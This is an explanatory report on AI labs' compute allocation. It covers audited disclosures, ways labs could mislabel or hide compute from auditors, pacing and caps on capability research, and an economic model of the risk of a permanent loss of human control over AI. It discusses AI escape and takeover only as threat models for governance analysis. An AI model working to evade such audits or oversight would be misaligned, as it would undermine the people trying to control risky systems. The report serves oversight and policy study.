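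Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the fine-tuning is capability research. If the lab classifies the measurement as a separate job, it probably isn't capability research, and the project would add 2,000 GPU-hours to the lab's safety total. If the lab applies the rule to the project as a whole, the measurement is capability research too, and the project would add nothing. If the lab instead classifies work by the team's purpose, the whole project is safety research and would add 14,600 GPU-hours.

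If "any" positive effect on capabilities is taken literally, very little work would count as safety, since even an interpretability study might give someone an idea for a better model. Elsewhere Dean and Larsen describe non-capability R&D as work with "minimal" capability effects, which is more practical but requires someone to judge what is minimal. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact line isn't that important as long as a lab can't use compute from the non-capability category to make large capability gains.

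Dividing compute into capability and non-capability work is reasonable for checking whether a lab has slowed its capability research, but it is less helpful for measuring safety research. Some work is neither capability nor safety research, such as a study of how people use a chatbot, so a lab could increase its non-capability compute without doing any more safety research.

A lab may also not know what effect a project will have when it runs it. A lab might well have classified the first experiments in reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research, although the method later made chatbots much better products. If the lab waits to see what comes of each project, it will have to revise its figures for years. It would be simpler to classify work by what the lab could reasonably expect at the time, and to classify later experiments with the same method differently once its commercial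 value is clear.

Under Dean and Larsen's rule, much of the compute that OpenAI promised for alignment in 2023 could count as capability research, because building the automated researcher that the Superalignment team planned means training a more capable AI. The problem remains, since OpenAI wrote in its September account that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and the same system could just as easily work on making the next model more capable. A sensible division would count the compute for building the system as capability research and the compute for running it on alignment problems as safety research.

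A lab could avoid many of these arguments by reporting mixed work separately. The example lab would report 5,000 chips for safety, 6,000 for mixed projects and 15,000 for other capability research outside the frontier run, and readers could apply whichever rule they preferred. If every project with some capability benefit counts against a lab's safety share, managers may avoid safety methods that improve the product, even though other labs are most likely to adopt those methods. A separate category would remove that incentive.

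### How verified disclosures would work

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, wants labs to publish regular reports on how they use compute and have outside auditors verify them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents these reports as a first step towards pacing, which means deliberately delaying more capable AI. The reports would also help enforce other safeguards. For example, an auditor can't confirm that a lab monitors all its training runs if the lab may have chips the auditor doesn't know about.

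In the first step Dean and Larsen describe, the lab logs every workload in a database, with the GPU-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. For an R&D job, the log also records the owner, the code and the datasets, and links the job to any agent that started it and any other jobs or agents the job started. These links matter more as agents take over the work, because one researcher's request may lead to hundreds of jobs that nobody launched by hand.

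For customer traffic, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the lab later trains on it. The lab also keeps the transcript unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. The log records internal use of models in a similar way and links each entry to any R&D jobs launched by that use. It also links each monitoring job to the work it monitors.

The lab then converts all its chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the workloads with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. One entry in Dean and Larsen's illustration is an R&D job of 12,400 GPU-hours that runs a script called "evals.py" on a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". From the names alone, it could be a test for dangerous behavior or a check on practice tasks for the next training run. To tell which, a reviewer would have to read the code and perhaps ask the job's owner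 what happened to the results.

The lab also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips for replacing failed ones, time lost to breakdowns, and new racks that haven't started work. Without this category, the uses wouldn't add up to the whole fleet, and an auditor couldn't tell idle chips from hidden ones.

Dean and Larsen give an example of the result for a lab that isn't slowing down:

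| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These numbers are illustrative but close to Anthropic's. Non-capability R&D is 4 percent of all compute and 5.9 percent of R&D compute. If the lab counted its safeguard classifiers as safety work, it could report 8 percent of all compute instead of 4.

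Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. A continuous series is much better than Anthropic's single week, because the lab can't choose a flattering period. Each report would explain the method, the chip conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and the estimated error. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute.

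The random sample is useful for catching mislabelled projects. If they used a tenth of the compute in that category, 30 independent draws would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If they used only 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent, but a year of fortnightly reports would include about 16 draws from mislabelled projects. The sample works only if the descriptions are accurate, and the lab would write them, so auditors would need to compare at least some of them with the code.

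At first, a lab could include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish. Dean and Larsen want it to move soon to a channel with heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive and board facing real liability to check the figures much more carefully themselves.

In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the report. Lifland thinks the allocation should ideally be public, but considers verification more important. A lab that wanted to hide its research strategy from competitors could therefore still show the full records to an auditor.

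### How a lab could cheat

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the lab used the compute visible to the auditor as claimed, and that the lab has no other compute.

Mislabelling is the easiest way to cheat on the first part. A manager who knows that the lab wants a higher safety share may honestly describe a borderline project as safety research. If hundreds of managers do this, the lab's figure will be too high even though nobody has lied. Dean and Larsen count mislabelling among the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can happen without explicit deception. By default, they classify mixed work as capability research, which leaves managers less room to choose the favourable label.

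A lab could also hide AI research in customer traffic. It could release a model, have a friendly outside company use it for the research, and bring the results back in. The work would be logged as a paying customer's usage, and under a zero-data-retention agreement the auditor would have no transcript to read. Dean and Larsen would log whether customer traffic feeds into training, which would catch the most direct version of this but not a useful research idea sent back by email.

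A lab could also use a competitor's model for its own research. The competitor would then report that compute as serving customers. If two labs did this for each other, both could report less capability research than they were doing. An auditor who examined only one lab's chips would miss this, so the auditor would also need to see what AI services the lab buys.

Hiding chips is harder but could matter more. Two percent of a fleet of a million H100-equivalents is 20,000, about a fifth of OpenAI's total at the end of 2023. A lab might hide chips by renting them through another company or reporting them as idle. Auditors could compare the lab's records with its cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use, which is far higher when chips are working than when they are idle.

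A lab could also overstate its safety team's computing power when converting between chips, by counting the team's old A100s as equal to H100s. Publishing the conversion rates, as Dean and Larsen propose, makes this easy to spot.

### How accurate an audit could be

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. The 6 percent figure is an estimate of how a future audit would perform, not a result from a real one. It assumes that the logs are complete, that auditors can find all the lab's chips, and that reviewers can recognise disguised capability research.

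If the 6 percent means percentage points of all compute, the audit would be accurate enough for its main purpose. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 66 percent of the lab's compute without pacing (including the customer traffic that feeds into training) and 20 percent with pacing. An auditor could still tell the two apart with an error of 6 points either way.

An error of 6 percentage points of total compute would make the safety share almost meaningless, because a reported 4 percent could be anything from zero to 10 percent. A lab could halve or double its safety research without the audit detecting the change. If the error is instead 6 percent of each category's own figure, the true value would lie between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent, and the audit would detect either change. A published disclosure should therefore give a separate error range for safety research, in GPU-hours.

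A lab could test this before any law requires it. It could plant a few dozen mislabelled jobs, some obvious and some carefully disguised, in its records for a past month and give those records to auditors. The fraction the auditors found would measure part of the error. The lab could also ask two groups of reviewers to classify the same jobs independently. If one group put 4 percent of compute in the safety category and the other put 8 percent, the definitions would need work before anyone relied on the number.

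Anthropic is in a good position to try it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) confirms that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has said that such evaluators will monitor measurements like its compute split. The evaluators could start with the jobs that Anthropic ran from July 13 to July 20 and check whether they also get 6 percent.

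## How much compute safety research should get, and who should give it up

Auditors could confirm that safety work took 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026 and still not know whether that was enough. The US government hasn't settled how much is enough either. In a White House accord that September, six AI and chip companies promised monitoring and independent audits, but Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

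As long as a lab's supply of compute is fixed, any extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. The proposals differ on how much safety research should get and on which of the two should give it up.

### A third of the research budget

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and coauthors argued that work on safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D budgets, according to Gan. These budgets cover salaries as well as chips, but Anthropic could not have reached a third through salaries alone. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.9 billion on compute and $1.7 billion on personnel. If two-thirds of the compute went to R&D and every employee counted as R&D staff, its R&D budget was about $8.3 billion, and a third of that was $2.8 billion. Even if every employee had worked on safety, Anthropic would still have needed to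 spend $1.1 billion on safety compute, or about 16 percent of its R&D compute.

If the example lab applied the target to its 60,000 R&D chips, its safety team would have 20,000 chips instead of 5,000. If the extra 15,000 all came from capability research outside the frontier run, that research would drop from 21,000 chips to 6,000.

There is a good reason to set a minimum share of compute for safety research above what labs choose, though it doesn't show that the minimum should be a third. If an AI system escapes human control, most of the harm falls on people outside the lab, so a lab that weighs only its own losses will devote too little compute to preventing it. But a third is a round number, and a critic could fairly ask which experiments would use that much compute. A safety team with more compute than good ideas would run weak projects, or take on product work labeled as safety research.

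### Minimum shares and a cap on capability research

The AI Futures Project has made two proposals that would limit capability research directly. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested that the US government require labs to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers and another for "transparent" safety research, for example 70 percent and 25 percent. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including training the next model.

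"Transparent" means that the lab publishes all the code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to decide whether each project was really safety research, because a lab that used the compute for capability research would be giving its results to competitors. The exceptions are the weak point because a lab could use them to hide other work. They are needed because some valuable safety research, such as a study of how a model could help someone make a pathogen, is too dangerous to publish.

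Dean and Larsen proposed a cap on capability compute in November. In their example, a lab cuts capability R&D from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Safeguard classifiers and non-capability R&D each rise from 4 to 11 percent.

Non-capability R&D, which includes safety research, would then be 37 percent of R&D compute, up from 6 percent. That would be above Bengio's third, but mainly because total R&D would have shrunk from 68 to 30 percent of the fleet. If R&D stayed at 68 percent, the same amount of non-capability work would be only 16 percent of it. A lab can therefore meet a target for safety's share of R&D without giving safety researchers many more chips.

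Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. The cap in their example is looser, at 20 percent, so the delay would be shorter. They think even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

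A cap slows useful AI whether or not the danger turns out to be real. IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional version. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and would reward labs for moving compute and talent out of that research, but only after a threshold is crossed. Waiting for evidence makes sense if someone can detect the crossing promptly. METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly passed an early warning threshold, but it did so 16 weeks later, which is a long time if AI is speeding up its own development.

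Customers might also be unable to use so much compute, which in Dean and Larsen's example is 2.7 times what they got before. Labs that ration customers' usage could sell some of the extra compute immediately, but the rest might sit idle unless prices fell.

### More time instead of a larger share

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but current models offer plenty to study.

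Extra time helps safety research even if its share of compute stays the same. If the example lab delays its next step by a year, its safety team gets another 5,000 chip-years, the same gain as doubling the team's chips for one year. Unlike extra chips, the delay also gives people another year to think.

Anthropic has taken some small steps in this direction. It postponed pre-training its next model from November to at least January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Lifland and colleagues had suggested about nine months for a similar rule. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the wait applies to research on making future models more capable, so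 safety researchers could use the new model two weeks before capability researchers. That is a real advantage for safety teams, but it doesn't give them a larger share of compute.

The training delay helped Anthropic shift staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This work is valuable, but it protects current systems more than it advances the alignment research Amodei wanted the extra time for.

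Critics disagree with Amodei about how much time would be enough and whether Anthropic has it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for alignment work. If Anthropic slowed down alone with so short a lead, it would soon be studying models weaker than its rivals'. Amodei's plan calls for coordination between companies and then between countries, so this objection applies mainly to what Anthropic does before that coordination exists.

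Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-policing by the industry, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A lab's leaders can choose a pace that suits the company, and Anthropic's 14 days are at most a quarter of what Amodei thought right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the more basic assumption that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is wrong, a few months or a few percentage points of compute will not be enough.

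### Whether chips are what safety research lacks

More compute would do little good if safety teams are short of people or ideas rather than compute. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Wen and colleagues also called human researchers the bottleneck for alignment research there. If a rule quadrupled Anthropic's safety compute next month, most of the added chips might sit idle.

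The experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests otherwise. Its members had planned experiments, but executives refused to give them the chips. Both accounts can be right, since they come from different companies and years. A low share of compute is also weak evidence that a team needs little, because researchers who expect a refusal may stop proposing large experiments.

Automated researchers weaken the argument further, because they let a lab turn compute into labor. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says that safety progress takes time but that automated alignment research helps a lot. Chen and colleagues estimate that inference for one agent costs about $4 an hour, roughly the hourly price of two H100-equivalents. At that rate, 5,000 extra chips could run about 2,400 agents, or fewer if the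 agents also needed chips for experiments. But the example lab's 50 safety researchers could not properly supervise that many.

A shortage of people is a good reason not to force a very large share of compute on safety teams immediately, but it doesn't justify keeping the share at 6 percent as agents improve. It also strengthens the case for slowing capability research, because if safety knowledge comes mainly from people thinking and studying models, what they need most is time.

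### A model of the trade-off

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a mathematical model that compares the two sources of extra safety compute. A lab divides its compute into a share x for capability research, s for safety research and i for customers:

x + s + i = 1

At "full speed" the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that period, at this pace:

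pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and xK is the part used for capability research. φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F. It grows tenfold by the end because better models speed up research. The exponent ε is how strongly the pace depends on compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so halving the compute reduces the pace to about 71 percent of what it was. Greenblatt's formula for AI research has a similar exponent on compute, 0.45.

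The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control. Its chance of happening in any month is roughly the hazard:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up every month that a dangerous model exists. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves all later hazard. Slower progress lets safety knowledge build up before each more dangerous step, but it also adds months of state risk.

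Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning at the 5 percent share comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the dedicated compute.

A regulator then chooses the shares that make catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers can lose only a fixed amount of service. In the main case, this is 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No capability milestone can come more than a year late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

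### Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent

Doubling safety's share of compute speeds up learning by about 21 percent, since ½ + ½ × √2 is about 1.21. This assumption is cautious compared with Greenblatt's formula, which gives a 37 percent gain from doubling a team's compute.

If the five points come from capability research, its share falls from 50 to 45 percent, and its pace at a given date and capability falls to √(45 ÷ 50), or 95 percent. If they come from customers, they lose 5 of their 45 points, a ninth of their compute, and the pace doesn't change. Putting these shares into Gan's equations gives the following results:

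| | Full speed | Five points from customers | Five points from capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, safety, customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 45%, 10%, 45% |
| Length of the period | 18 months | 18 months | 18.6 months |
| Services customers lose | None | 5.7% | 5.8% or 10.8% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 65% | 63% |

Customers lose a smaller percentage of services than of compute because Gan assumes they give up their least valuable uses first. The research cut delays the end of the period by only about 18 days because the lab's fleet keeps growing. The research cut reduces the risk slightly more than the customer cut does because researchers have more time to learn before the most capable models arrive.

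How much customers lose from the research cut depends on whether the chips used for capability research can serve them once the period ends and the research no longer needs those chips. If the chips can serve customers immediately, customers lose 10.8 percent, because every month of delay postpones a much larger service. If the chips can't, customers lose 5.8 percent, mainly because better models arrive later.

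The model doesn't identify an ideal safety share, because that depends on how much service customers should give up. It can show what each increase buys. If capability research keeps 50 percent and customers pay for everything at a constant rate, the results are these:

| Safety share of all compute | Safety share of R&D compute | Services customers lose | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
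| 5% | 9% | None | 75% |
| 10% | 17% | 5.7% | 65% |
| 14.8% | 23% | 11.5% | 58% |
| 25% | 33% | 25% | 46% |
| 30.7% | 38% | 34.5% | 41% |

The first five percentage points of compute given to safety research reduce the risk by ten percentage points. Raising safety's share from 10 to 25 percent, which would reach a third of R&D compute, takes three times as many chips and reduces the risk by another 19 points.

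### When customers should pay

Gan compares taking a little more compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces more risk for each unit of service they lose if they can use more than 63.5 percent of compute once capability research has finished. Below that share, taking it from capability research reduces more.

If all the chips that capability research frees can serve customers, the customer share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so the compute for safety research should come from that share. It should come from capability research if none of those chips can serve customers, because the customer share then stays at 45 percent. Anthropic's filing supports both possibilities. In it, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" but warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may not suit its needs if those needs change.

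With the 11.5 percent limit on lost services, the best plan Gan found that takes compute only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best plan that can also cut capability research. The option to cut research matters more at a lab that already uses most of its compute for it. If research uses 65 percent of the compute and the freed chips can't serve customers, a plan that can also cut research lowers the risk by a further 8.5 points.

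Anthropic may be such a lab. In Gan's model, cutting capability research is the better choice once it uses more than 64 percent of compute, even if customers could use every freed chip. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so Anthropic's capability research share could be below 64 percent. OpenAI's R&D share was about half in 2025, so whether cutting research is the better choice there depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use.

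Gan's model also leaves out revenue. It takes the fleet's growth as given, but labs pay for new chips partly with revenue from customers. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in a little over twice that. If customers lost a ninth of their compute and cut their spending in proportion, Anthropic would lose about $1.2 billion a quarter. The loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic could cut its least profitable traffic first, but it would still reduce what the company could spend on chips later, including chips for safety. Including revenue would make taking compute from customers more expensive than it is in the model.

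For a lab with close rivals, one advantage of taking compute from customers is that it doesn't delay any capability milestones. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is less than a month, Anthropic could still move customer compute into safety research without falling behind technically.

### The case for spending early

With the same 11.5 percent limit on lost services, changing the safety share over time reduces the risk of catastrophe more than keeping it constant. The best plan Gan tested starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, then lowers the share in steps until it is back at 5 percent when capability is halfway to its endpoint. This plan reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent, under which customers lose the same amount of services, reduces it to 58 percent.

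Knowledge gained early is worth more because it reduces the risk of every later step. Giving compute to safety research early also takes less from customers, because the fleet is smaller and the models are less useful. With compute doubling every six months, 1 percent of the fleet at month 18 is eight times as much compute as 1 percent at the start.

That growth is also a reason for doubt. In the baseline model, learning depends on safety's share of the fleet, not on the number of chips. But a team that needs 10,000 chips to retrain a large model can't do that with a third of a small fleet. If learning depends partly on the amount of compute, one reason for spending early disappears, although early knowledge still protects against more of the danger.

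Safety research may also become more productive as models improve. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were hardly worth studying implies that it already has, and the Superalignment team planned to use most of its compute once better models could do the research. In Gan's model, raising the safety share relative to the customer share over time could make sense only if productivity rose by a factor of more than 3.16 over the 18 months. A rise that large is conceivable if automated researchers become much better, so a lab might sensibly give safety research a lot of compute at the start but keep more than 5 percent for later.

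### Which assumptions change the answer

The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on assumed inputs and is not a forecast. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. If the full-speed risk is instead 25 percent and the pause reduces it to 10 percent, the early-spending plan leaves a risk of about 14 percent. If the full-speed risk is 5 percent, the plan leaves 2.6 percent. The model therefore calculates what more safety research would achieve, assuming such research works well, and can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

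Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI overtakes the best experts, perhaps because AI still under control could then help align its successors. In a test where the danger continues, a constant plan within the same 11.5 percent limit leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The break-even point barely changes, so the conclusion about who should give up compute depends much less on this assumption than the risk figures do.

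Other assumptions reverse the answer about who should pay:

| Changed assumption | Break-even customer share | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on whether freed chips can serve customers |
| Capability research uses 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research uses 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| ε is 0.3 | 98.2% | Capability research |
| ε is 1 | 41.1% | Customers |
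| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Extra customer compute loses value faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Extra customer compute loses value more slowly | 42.9% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |

A figure above 100 percent means that taking compute from capability research hurts customers less, however much compute they can use. When ε is low, cutting research compute hardly slows progress, so customers lose little. When ε is 1, a 10 percent cut in research compute slows progress by 10 percent.

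If nine-tenths of safety learning comes from people and existing models, extra chips for safety research help little, but extra time is valuable. In the model, slowing capability research is therefore more attractive than rationing customers, but only if safety research is reasonably productive. If it is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the extra months add more danger than the research done in them removes.

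The value of customer compute is the hardest of these to settle. Gan cites estimates that when prices fall slightly, customers' use of AI rises by only a slightly larger percentage. In the model, this implies that extra compute quickly loses value to customers, which strongly favors taking chips from them last. But those estimates measure short-run behavior, and customers may find many more uses if prices stay low.

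### Safety research that also improves capability

Any fixed safety share is harder to interpret when safety research also makes models more capable. Suppose two chips of safety research advance capability as much as one chip of capability research. At full speed, the lab then has the equivalent of 52.5 percent of its compute devoted to capability, 50 from capability research and 2.5 from safety. If it moves five points from capability research to safety, the equivalent falls to 50 percent. With ε at 1/2, the pace drops by 2.4 percent, compared with 5.1 percent if safety research added nothing to capability.

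If the five points come from compute used to serve customers, the equivalent rises to 55 percent and capability research speeds up by 2.4 percent. A lab that raised its safety share this way to gain time would lose time, even if all the added compute went to real safety research.

These spillovers aren't always bad, since the safety knowledge is still worth having and customers get better models sooner. Gan tested what happens when a regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. When safety research doesn't improve capability, a fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than a rule chosen with full knowledge. When it does, the difference can reach 5.9 points, because safety research then delays progress less and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would require more of it. The difference disappears if the regulator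 first learns whether spillovers exist, but stays at 5.9 points if the regulator learns only whether safety research is unusually weak.

A lab can also meet a 10 percent minimum for safety research by choosing projects that help its next model, such as better feedback methods or automated researchers, and dropping those that might delay it. Lifland and colleagues propose publishing everything, which makes this less attractive but passes any capability gains on to rival labs. Dean and Larsen's cap counts mixed work as capability research, so a lab can't use such work to get around the limit. But under a tight cap, work on a new training method that makes models both safer and more capable has to compete for chips with the frontier run.

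A lab could set a minimum amount of compute for safety research that has little effect on capability, and a cap on compute for all work that advances capability. Suppose the example lab guaranteed 10,000 chips for that safety research and limited capability and mixed research to a combined 45,000. Its frontier run uses 30,000, which would leave 15,000 for other capability research and mixed projects, compared with 21,000 now. If the lab reclassified a mixed project as safety research to make room under the cap, auditors could test that with a single question, how much the project had helped the next model.
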